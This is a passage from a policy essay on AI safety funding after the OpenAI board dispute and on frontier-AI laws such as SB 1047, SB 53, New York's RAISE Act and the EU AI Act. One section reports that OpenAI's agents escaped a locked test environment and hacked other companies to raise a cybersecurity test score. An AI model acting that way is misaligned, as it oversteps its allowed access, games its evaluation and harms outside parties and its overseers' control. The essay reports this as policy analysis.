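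According to TIME, negotiations over the AI Act stalled in November because France, Germany and Italy objected to strict rules for general-purpose models, also called foundation models. In early December the negotiators agreed on a law that still covered these models. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* takes credit for defeating the exemption. Brando Benifei had used the OpenAI dispute to argue for regulation during the negotiations, so the dispute may also have helped his side.

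## Where the funders' money went

Grant records are a useful check on what people said about the OpenAI dispute, because money a funder spends on policy work cannot be spent on something else. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant for a seat on OpenAI's board ran for three years from 2017. By the time the board dismissed Sam Altman, that money had long been spent, and Open Philanthropy had given more than three times as much to a single policy centre in Washington.

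### The board seat and the policy centre

The OpenAI grant came to $10 million a year. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* also lists grants of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years that August, which brought CSET's total to about $102 million. Open Philanthropy therefore began spending more on policy than on the board seat in 2019, almost five years before the dispute, though the yearly amounts were nearly the same at first.

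Open Philanthropy funded CSET to brief officials on AI and train people for policy jobs, not to advocate regulation. It worried that regulating AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and listed the chance that CSET would attract regulators too early among the grant's risks.

Open Philanthropy's categories also don't clearly separate spending on company boards from spending on government policy. Its 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, by Luke Muehlhauser, defined AI governance to include norms and institutions inside companies as well as laws. Muehlhauser guessed that between 35 and 90 percent of the OpenAI grant had supported governance, compared with more than 90 percent of the first CSET grant. A total of "governance" grants will therefore include some of the money for the board seat.

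Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that were at least partly for governance, including 22 that he rated as more than 90 percent for governance. Open Philanthropy made three of those 22 in 2017 and 14 in 2020, mostly to universities and think tanks. Many were small, so the number of grants is a poor guide to spending, but the funder was clearly expanding its policy work before Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021.

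He also explained why Open Philanthropy did not simply pay people to campaign for regulation. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might make AI safer, or they might push its development to countries with lower standards. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100, or 40 units. If it also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 20, or 20 units. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but the added risk halves its expected benefit per dollar.

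### Open Philanthropy after the dispute

The AI governance team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) issued its first open call for proposals in July 2024, eight months after the dispute. The *Request for Proposals* lists six subjects: technical tools for governance, government policy, policies for frontier companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. The section on companies covers work on model tests, incident reporting, outside audits and "red lines" for more capable models, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require. It does not mention directors or charters. This omission is weak evidence that the funder had lost interest in boards, because an open call for proposals is not a way to get a board seat.

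The call closed in January 2026. The funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to keep increasing its governance grants but wanted its staff to look for gaps themselves instead of reading applications.

Alexander Berger, who runs the organization, published a review in March 2025 that is harder to fit with the popular account. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* called policy progress in 2024 "disappointing". California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill, the Senate's forums had led to no meaningful law, and an organized lobby against safety regulation had appeared. Berger had not expected so much opposition and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overreaching.

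His main regret about spending was that Open Philanthropy had given too little to technical research. It had committed roughly $50 million to this research in 2024, a pace he thought was too slow, and planned to give at least another $40 million within months. He blamed the delay on difficulty hiring and disappointing results from earlier grants. If Open Philanthropy had concluded from the OpenAI dispute that only governments could make AI safe, he would more likely have regretted neglecting policy.

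Later in 2025, Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, took a firmer position on government's role than Muehlhauser had in 2020. They wrote that governments "have a crucial role to play" and should use policies they already had. They valued, among other work, proposals to make large developers adopt safety practices, such as California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress. They remained sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

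The same list includes private governance, in the form of companies' promises to add precautions as their models become more dangerous and safety standards from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Berger and Oehlsen evidently saw government action as an addition to work with companies. They said the field had changed since the early years because of faster technical progress, wider agreement about the worst risks, new evidence of models misbehaving, and AI's growing importance to national security, but did not list OpenAI's board as a reason.

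Several grants fit this strategy. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received a two-year grant of $11.5 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, a charity linked to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. After July 2024 it gave the RAND Corporation $6 million to spend as its president, Jason Matheny, saw fit. Open Philanthropy had already trusted Matheny with $55 million in 2019, when he was CSET's first director. The three newer grants total $20.5 million, well below the 2019 grant.

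Staffing is better evidence of a growing commitment to Washington. In July 2026 Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, became Coefficient Giving's first managing director of public policy. He took charge of US AI policy, government relations, and a fund for economic growth, and was building a team, according to Coefficient's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Muehlhauser, whom Jaan Tallinn had wanted on Anthropic's board, had run the US work until then, and he renamed his own team to emphasize international policy.

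Policy work has also changed how Coefficient invests. In October 2026 it said that when it and Good Ventures, its main donors' foundation, invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The purpose is to keep its policy grants independent of any financial interest in companies that the policies would affect, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to funders from Manifund, a small grantmaking platform. Shares can give an investor influence, so Coefficient is giving up a possible means of company governance for the sake of its policy work. This is a rare example of policy work displacing company governance, though the companies are not necessarily frontier developers.

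### What the totals count

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown sharply since the dispute, though its published totals do not all cover the same work. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which it published in September 2026, lists $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

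These sums cover technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organizations). Coefficient counts biosecurity separately and does not mention policy, so the totals apparently leave out most policy grants. They still include some policy-related spending, because some field-building money trains people for government jobs.

Manifund reached a higher figure for 2025, $409.3 million, by adding up grants on two of Coefficient's public lists. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which covers policy as well as technical work, gave $324.3 million, and the GCR Opportunities Fund, for global catastrophic risks, gave $85 million. An earlier edition of the bulletin put the total at $400 million.

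| Figure | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $168 million | 2024 | Technical safety, security and field-building, from Coefficient Giving |
| $351 million | 2025 | The same work |
| $409 million | 2025 | Public grants from two funds, including policy, added up by Manifund |
| More than $1 billion | 2026, expected | Technical safety, security and field-building, from Coefficient Giving |
| Around $1 billion | 2026, expected | All AI work, including policy, plus biosecurity, from a Coefficient Giving job notice |

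The two figures for 2025 are compatible because Manifund's covers more kinds of work and Coefficient's can include grants that never appeared on the public lists. Coefficient's $351 million must include money from outside the main AI fund, because it is more than that fund's entire public total, even with policy included.

Coefficient Giving's two forecasts for 2026 are harder to reconcile. In the job notice, it expected to give about $1 billion in total, but by September it expected to give more than $1 billion even without counting policy or the $150 million it had already given to biosecurity. The figure in the job notice was probably a rougher estimate.

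### Policy's share before and after

If the $409 million were all of Coefficient's AI giving in 2025, and $351 million of it went to technical work, security and field-building, the remaining $58 million would be for policy. By this crude estimate, policy would account for 14 percent of the total, and the grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would make up about a fifth of the policy money.

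The true share could be higher, because some of the $351 million may not have been on the public lists, in which case policy could make up more of the grants that were. It could be lower if some of the GCR Opportunities Fund's grants were unrelated to AI.

Before the dispute, in January 2019, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET, worth $55 million. In 2017, Benjamin Hoffman had counted less than $60 million in Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, including the one to OpenAI. If Open Philanthropy gave no more than $25 million to other AI work between that count and the CSET grant, its total was under $140 million, and CSET received at least 39 percent of it.

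These estimates are too rough to prove that policy's share of the money fell. The earlier one depends heavily on a single grant that paid for five years of work, and it stops well before 2023. But the estimates don't suggest that policy's share rose after the board's defeat.

Shares of funding can easily mislead in the years around the dispute, because technical grants were shrinking. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, sorted Open Philanthropy's AI grants into policy and non-policy, mostly by their names, and then divided the non-policy grants by subject. Excluding evaluations, which test what models can do, technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, with only $10.8 million projected for 2024.

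As an illustration, if policy grants had stayed at $40 million a year, policy's share of the combined money would still have risen from 39 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2023, and almost all of 2023 came before the dispute. In 2024, policy's share would have jumped to 79 percent under the projection, but fallen slightly to 44 percent under Berger's later figure of $50 million for technical research, about half of which went to benchmarks for AI agents. The choice of figure therefore determines whether funding appears to turn sharply to policy after November 2023.

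The growth since then has gone largely to research. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving, which is more than all three CSET grants combined. Coefficient has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress with data that policymakers can also use. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after their first conversation.

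Policy spending has probably grown as well, since Coefficient planned to increase it and hired people to do so. But this looks like part of the growth in its whole budget, not money moved from board seats. The only known grant for a board seat at an AI company had ended around 2020, so there was little left to move.

How funders divide their money depends on their staff as well as their strategy. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post from Coefficient, predicts that a new AI grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Hiring one more technical specialist could therefore change the division of money more than a change of mind about regulation would. Open Philanthropy made a similar point in 2020, when it explained that its governance spending varied widely from year to year depending on staff time and the opportunities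 it found.

### Grants that the records leave out

The public lists are especially incomplete for 2026. By mid-October they contained $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. Manifund could not find the grants to Resolution or Redwood in the lists. Even the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund was still changing. It fell from $97 million to $85 million in about two weeks, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

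Berger explained that the database generally leaves out grants that Open Philanthropy recommends to other donors, because Open Philanthropy does not want to take credit for their giving. Those donors supplied about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed across all causes in 2024. If they favor policy more or less than Good Ventures does, the public records will give a wrong impression of overall funding.

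*Announcing Trace* describes a newer database that combines records from hundreds of funders and can break them down by subject. The database would allow a better estimate of policy's share of funding, but it fills gaps with labeled guesses. For example, itemized grants make up only 9 percent of the estimated giving by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

Tax law keeps some political money out of these records. Private foundations in the United States pay a penalty tax if they earmark grants for lobbying. They can give a charity general support, but a charity that chooses the fixed legal limit on lobbying can spend at most $1 million a year on it, however large its budget. Charities may not support or oppose candidates. Donors who want to fund a lobbying campaign or influence an election therefore usually give to other kinds of organizations, and those gifts may not appear in a foundation's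 database.

Even permitted policy grants can be awkward for a charity. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants since 2017, closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-related work. Grant records therefore tend to understate what safety advocates spend on politics, probably by more in recent years, as lobbying and elections have become a larger part of the work.

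### Tallinn, Longview and newer funders

Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund listed his priorities in its November 2026 edition: certifying data centres, limiting the speed of AI development, liability laws, labelling, committees with a veto, and off-switches. He also wants to fund beneficial uses of AI, such as healthcare tools. A government would have to enforce most of the restrictions, as it would the cap on computing power he called for before the dispute.

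Tallinn's fund grew little over the next two years. It distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The total rose to $64 million in 2026 only because Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second donor. Of the $63 million recommended in that year's main round, Tallinn was paying about $34 million, roughly what the whole fund had given in 2025.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to AI, whereas earlier rounds gave a larger share to other subjects, such as nuclear war. The post attributes the change to advances in AI. Because the AI category combines technical and policy work, the figure doesn't show whether funding moved from one to the other.

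Tallinn has also kept trying to influence companies directly. The fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier AI laboratories, under independent supervision, check one another for security failures before a model's release. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of the prize. The companies would have to let the inspectors in voluntarily, so he is still willing to pay for some voluntary governance despite his doubts about it.

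Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has grown much faster. It directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. It set a target of $200 million for 2026 on a hiring page that it has since taken down. Its growth reflects new donors as much as a new strategy, and its published totals do not separate policy from research.

The Astralis Foundation is a clearer case of new money for governance. It raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months and planned to reach about $100 million in 2026. It supports international cooperation on AI in Asia, including China, and governance work in Europe. It is also exploring work on overseeing AI companies. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which protects its independence but rules out the close partnership that Open Philanthropy once wanted with OpenAI.

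### Election spending

Safety advocates have turned to government most openly in elections. Public First Action, which has $80 million, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million, two thirds of the $30 million that Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI over three years.

Its main opponent is Leading the Future, an industry-backed group that wants light national rules instead of separate state laws. The group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

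The order of events suggests that safety advocates began spending on elections mainly because the industry did. Public First Action's organizers attributed their own surge in donations to the industry's spending, and the spending contest began almost two years after the OpenAI dispute. Berger and Oehlsen had also noticed well-financed opposition to many safety efforts, which they thought was due to AI's growing economic importance.

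Anthropic's gift has made a frontier developer one of the larger known donors to the campaign for AI regulation. The money came from a company, not a safety funder, and the company has commercial interests in how governments regulate its competitors. Anthropic's leaders had to agree to the gift, and directors who worried about AI risk would have had a reason to support them. A seat on an AI company's board could therefore also be a way to get laws passed.

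## Laws and required disclosure as a substitute for directors

The AI laws that safety advocates have promoted since 2023 give officials and employees some of the powers of a company director. A director can question the chief executive, set limits on what the company does, protect an employee who objects, and vote to dismiss the people responsible for a breach. A law can require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, forbid certain releases, ban retaliation against whistleblowers, and impose fines. A company's staff may be able to force out directors by threatening to resign, but they can't remove an attorney general that way. However, officials work from outside the company, often learn of problems late, and have only the powers legislators gave them.

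### Wiener's outline bill

California's effort began in mid-September 2023, about nine weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline called SB 294. It was an intent bill, which cannot pass in the usual way and serves mainly to attract comments.

*Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, outlines a framework that would require companies to test their most advanced models for dangers and tell the state how they planned to respond to warning signs. A reviewing body would assess these plans and carry out extra audits. Companies that failed to take proper precautions would be liable for any resulting damage, and cloud providers would have to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model.

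Wiener said that lawmakers had let social media spread without guardrails and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Paul Christiano, whose research group advised on the bill, thought requiring companies to look for early signs of danger could remove most of the risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Neither mentioned company boards. The announcement also left out whistleblower protections, which Wiener's later bills included. The dispute might have inspired that addition, although whistleblower laws are common in other industries.

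### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's full bill, SB 1047, followed in 2024. The outside groups that formally backed it were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

By June 2024 the argument against relying on company governance had reached the California legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They warned that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and added that "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had published much the same conclusion a few weeks earlier. The state Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, but the letter surely helped its supporters.

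The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth that many operations, so the bill was aimed mostly at future models.

Before training such a model, a company would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the company would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned any release that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked each company every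 year from 2026, and a senior executive would have signed a yearly statement of compliance.

The attorney general could have asked a court to order a company to stop breaking the law, which could have meant stopping a release. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the company could also have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, or up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computation cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

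SB 1047 also proposed a nine-member public board, including experts in AI safety and weapons. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in the companies they oversaw, a restriction that also applied to most of OpenAI's directors. But the board would mainly have approved state regulations, such as those defining which models the law covered, and would have had no say over who ran a company.

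Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law limited to the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. Michigan Public (2024) also reported a concern that such rules could burden California's companies as they compete globally.

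Newsom did not think California should wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that it might need to act without Congress. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. His point about smaller models is fair, but it better supports adding rules for them than having none for large models. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations".

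### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. They compared the danger of secrecy to what happened when tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

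The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

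Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office. They have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 itself sets few limits on AI models. Each company writes its own framework, which sets out the abilities it considers dangerous and the precautions it will take, and the state can penalise the company for breaking it. The framework is somewhat like OpenAI's charter, except that the attorney general can enforce it. But companies can word their frameworks cautiously and vaguely. They can also weaken them later, as long as they publish any important change and the reason for it within 30 days.

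Wiener gave up most of SB 1047's stronger measures: the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the public board, the checks on cloud customers and the penalties tied to computing costs. An Assembly committee then added yearly outside audits to SB 53. The audits would start only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis.

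Legislators later removed the audits to satisfy the bill's opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which calls the final bill "very light-touch", lists other concessions from the same period. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the $100 million revenue threshold. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which excluded the outside testers companies hire to find flaws in their models.

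Disclosure probably survived because it placed little burden on developers and most large developers already practised some of it. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors were already doing. It added that, without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Disclosure also suited Newsom's demand for evidence, and it did not require officials to decide which models were too dangerous to release.

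Expert advice explains less of the result. The governor's experts had stressed independent evaluation, yet the audits were dropped. They had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, and trade groups cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that small companies could build powerful models. SB 53 kept its revenue threshold anyway. Newsom thus signed a law focused even more on the largest developers than the one he had vetoed, which suggests that he cared more about the cost to industry than the gap in coverage.

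### If a chief executive lies about a safety review

A chief executive could tell directors that the company's safety committee had approved a new model when the committee had never reviewed it. Former OpenAI directors and executives have accused Altman of giving inaccurate accounts of safety processes, which he denies doing deliberately.

A director in 2023 could have asked for the committee's records, spoken to its members privately and raised the matter with the rest of the board. A majority of directors could have delayed the release or dismissed the chief executive. But the director first had to suspect something, and an employee who knew the truth had little legal protection. The governor's experts pointed out that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may not have broken any law.

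Under SB 53, skipping a committee review is a violation if the company's published framework promises one before every release. When it releases a model, the company must also summarise the steps it took to follow the framework. A company that had skipped the review would have to either leave it out of the summary, which might attract questions, or falsely claim that it had taken place, which would be another violation.

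An employee responsible for managing these risks could report the lie anonymously inside the company. The company must share such reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone accused in the report. The other directors would therefore hear about the problem without relying on the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had no dependable way to do that in 2023.

The employee could also go to the attorney general. If the company retaliated, the employee could sue but would first have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Employees in other jobs can report violations under an older California law.

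The attorney general could sue the company for up to $1 million per violation. It is less clear whether lying to the directors would itself be illegal. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and doesn't specify an audience. But the company could argue that a private conversation between its chief executive and its directors is not a statement by the company, and a court would have to decide.

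Neither a lone director nor the attorney general, acting under SB 53, could stop the release. If the employee complained just after a quarterly report, the directors might not hear about it for three months, by which time millions of people could be using the model. Without audits, the lie might never come out if everyone who knew kept quiet. Only the board could dismiss the chief executive, and it would still need staff and investors to accept the decision.

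SB 53 would also have done little to help OpenAI's directors in 2023, since the leading models of the time were apparently well below its threshold. And it does not cover falsehoods unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as Altman's alleged failure to tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

The law relies on directors more than the word "substitute" suggests. It requires companies to pass employees' complaints to directors and to describe their internal governance, but it leaves directors to act on most of what they learn.

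### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in the version the legislature passed in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which bring it much closer to California's law.

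The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It omits the original act's whistleblower section. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce parts of the law and can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York can demand more information without passing another law. California would usually need new legislation to do the same.

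Large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company and its main owners, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement somewhat resembles a licence, except that the law does not let the office refuse a statement because it thinks a model is unsafe.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Officials can also consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to dangerous models below the threshold. These provisions partly address Newsom's objection to a law based only on size.

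A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold. It must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can examine the model itself, ask the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company for refusing.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
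|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 | Normally over 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Largest main penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
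| Could officials stop a model? | Yes, through a court | No | No | Yes |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, or 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue. The EU could fine the same company about $300 million. California's fine is too small to matter much to such a company, so the law depends more on bad publicity and on what directors, customers and other officials do with the disclosed information. EU fines are large enough to matter by themselves, though the Commission has had the power to impose them on makers of general-purpose models only since August. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

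### Pre-emption, China and the interests of large companies

Many companies would rather follow one federal law than a different one in every state. The National Law Review noted that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order cannot repeal state laws, but the federal government can challenge them in court and Congress can override them. SB 53 explicitly gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

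Wiener told KQED that he would love to have one effective federal law, but that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one. Anthropic also preferred a federal law but argued for SB 53 for the same reason. California tried to limit the conflict by letting developers meet its incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves one. It also barred its cities and counties from adding separate rules on catastrophic risk.

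The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is fairly weak while states copy each other. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York adopted most of its definitions. A company can meet both states' incident reporting deadlines by following New York's shorter one. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, thought alignment between the two states might also help their laws survive federal challenges. The complaint would be much stronger if dozens of states wrote their own definitions.

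Fear of losing to China is also a poor argument against disclosure, because SB 53 does not require anyone to delay a model. Compliance costs money, but most of the companies the law covers were already producing similar documents. New York's law also applies to foreign models that operate in the state, though a Chinese developer with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt from its main requirements. The fear is more reasonable when a law could stop American companies from training or releasing models, since foreign competitors could catch up in the meantime.

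Critics also suspect that large AI companies support regulation because it protects them from competitors. Anthropic did stand to gain from SB 53, which would bind its rivals to practices it already followed, and in its letter it praised the bill for creating "a level playing field". But the law spares small companies its most expensive duties, so it probably would not keep new companies out of the market. Several business groups also opposed it or demanded changes, partly because it exempted small developers.

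Licences and compulsory outside tests would deserve more suspicion, because an established company can spread their cost over far more revenue than a new one can. A weak federal law that large companies helped to write and that overrode stricter state laws would also deserve more suspicion.

### Proposals that would let governments stop a model

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

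SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Property damage counts only if it is part of a catastrophe costing over $1 billion. OpenAI would also have had to report the incident if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but whether they did is harder to judge. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, including AI models acting without a user's request and serious failures of technical controls, provided that these demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It would more likely have covered the escape and required a report within 72 hours.

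A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and were not asking for one now.

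An international agreement could bind competing companies at the same time, which no single company's board can do. It would also address much of the worry about China.

Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the OpenAI staff's letter against their directors in 2023, also signed the new letter. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists him among its signatories, who numbered 1,324 at the time, alongside Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories evidently wanted the government to help with something their companies could not do alone, but the letter does not propose a specific law or a power to stop a model.

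Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. He also wanted the government to have the power to block risky training, and companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

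Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give officials a narrower power to block models. According to The Next Web, they would have to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

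Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most drastic proposal in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits the bill treats as precursors. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

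Amodei's plan, Anthropic's draft and the Sanders–Casar bill would all let the government stop a model, but they differ greatly in how much the government would have to prove. Under Anthropic's draft, before anyone had used the model, officials might struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent because the company would hold most of the evidence. They would have a better chance if they had already received that evidence through disclosure laws, independent tests and protected employees. The Sanders–Casar bill largely avoids this problem by banning whole categories of AI in advance, at the risk of banning harmless systems.

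## Government institutes that test AI models

Officials who want to stop a dangerous model first need evidence that it is dangerous. Britain and the United States each have a small public institute that gathers such evidence by testing advanced models itself. Neither institute can block a model's release or make a company hand one over.

### From access to a report

The developer gives the institute access to a model, ideally some weeks before release. The developer may switch off the model's safeguards so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got round them. The testers set the model tasks in areas such as hacking and biology, or try to defeat the safeguards themselves. They report their findings to the developer and sometimes to the public. The developer normally decides whether to fix anything and when to release the model.

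ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts government AI testing with car safety. US government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. The AI institutes can test models and publish results, but they cannot set binding standards. According to LawAI, the Seoul Statement of Intent, a 2024 agreement between countries with such institutes, describes their role as research, testing and guidance.

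A company director can ask about the company's plans, its finances and the chief executive's honesty as well as its models, while government testers see mainly what the company chooses to show them. But testers can examine a model directly, whereas OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Testers can also compare competing companies' models, and they owe no duty to any of those companies. Their great disadvantage is that they cannot dismiss anyone, so a tester who finds a serious danger still has to persuade the company or another part of government to act.

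### The first staff and their later jobs

Britain and the United States both announced their institutes before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, so that dispute could only have affected what happened to the institutes afterwards. The British government committed £100 million to a taskforce in April 2023, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November. The US Commerce Department created its own institute the same month at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

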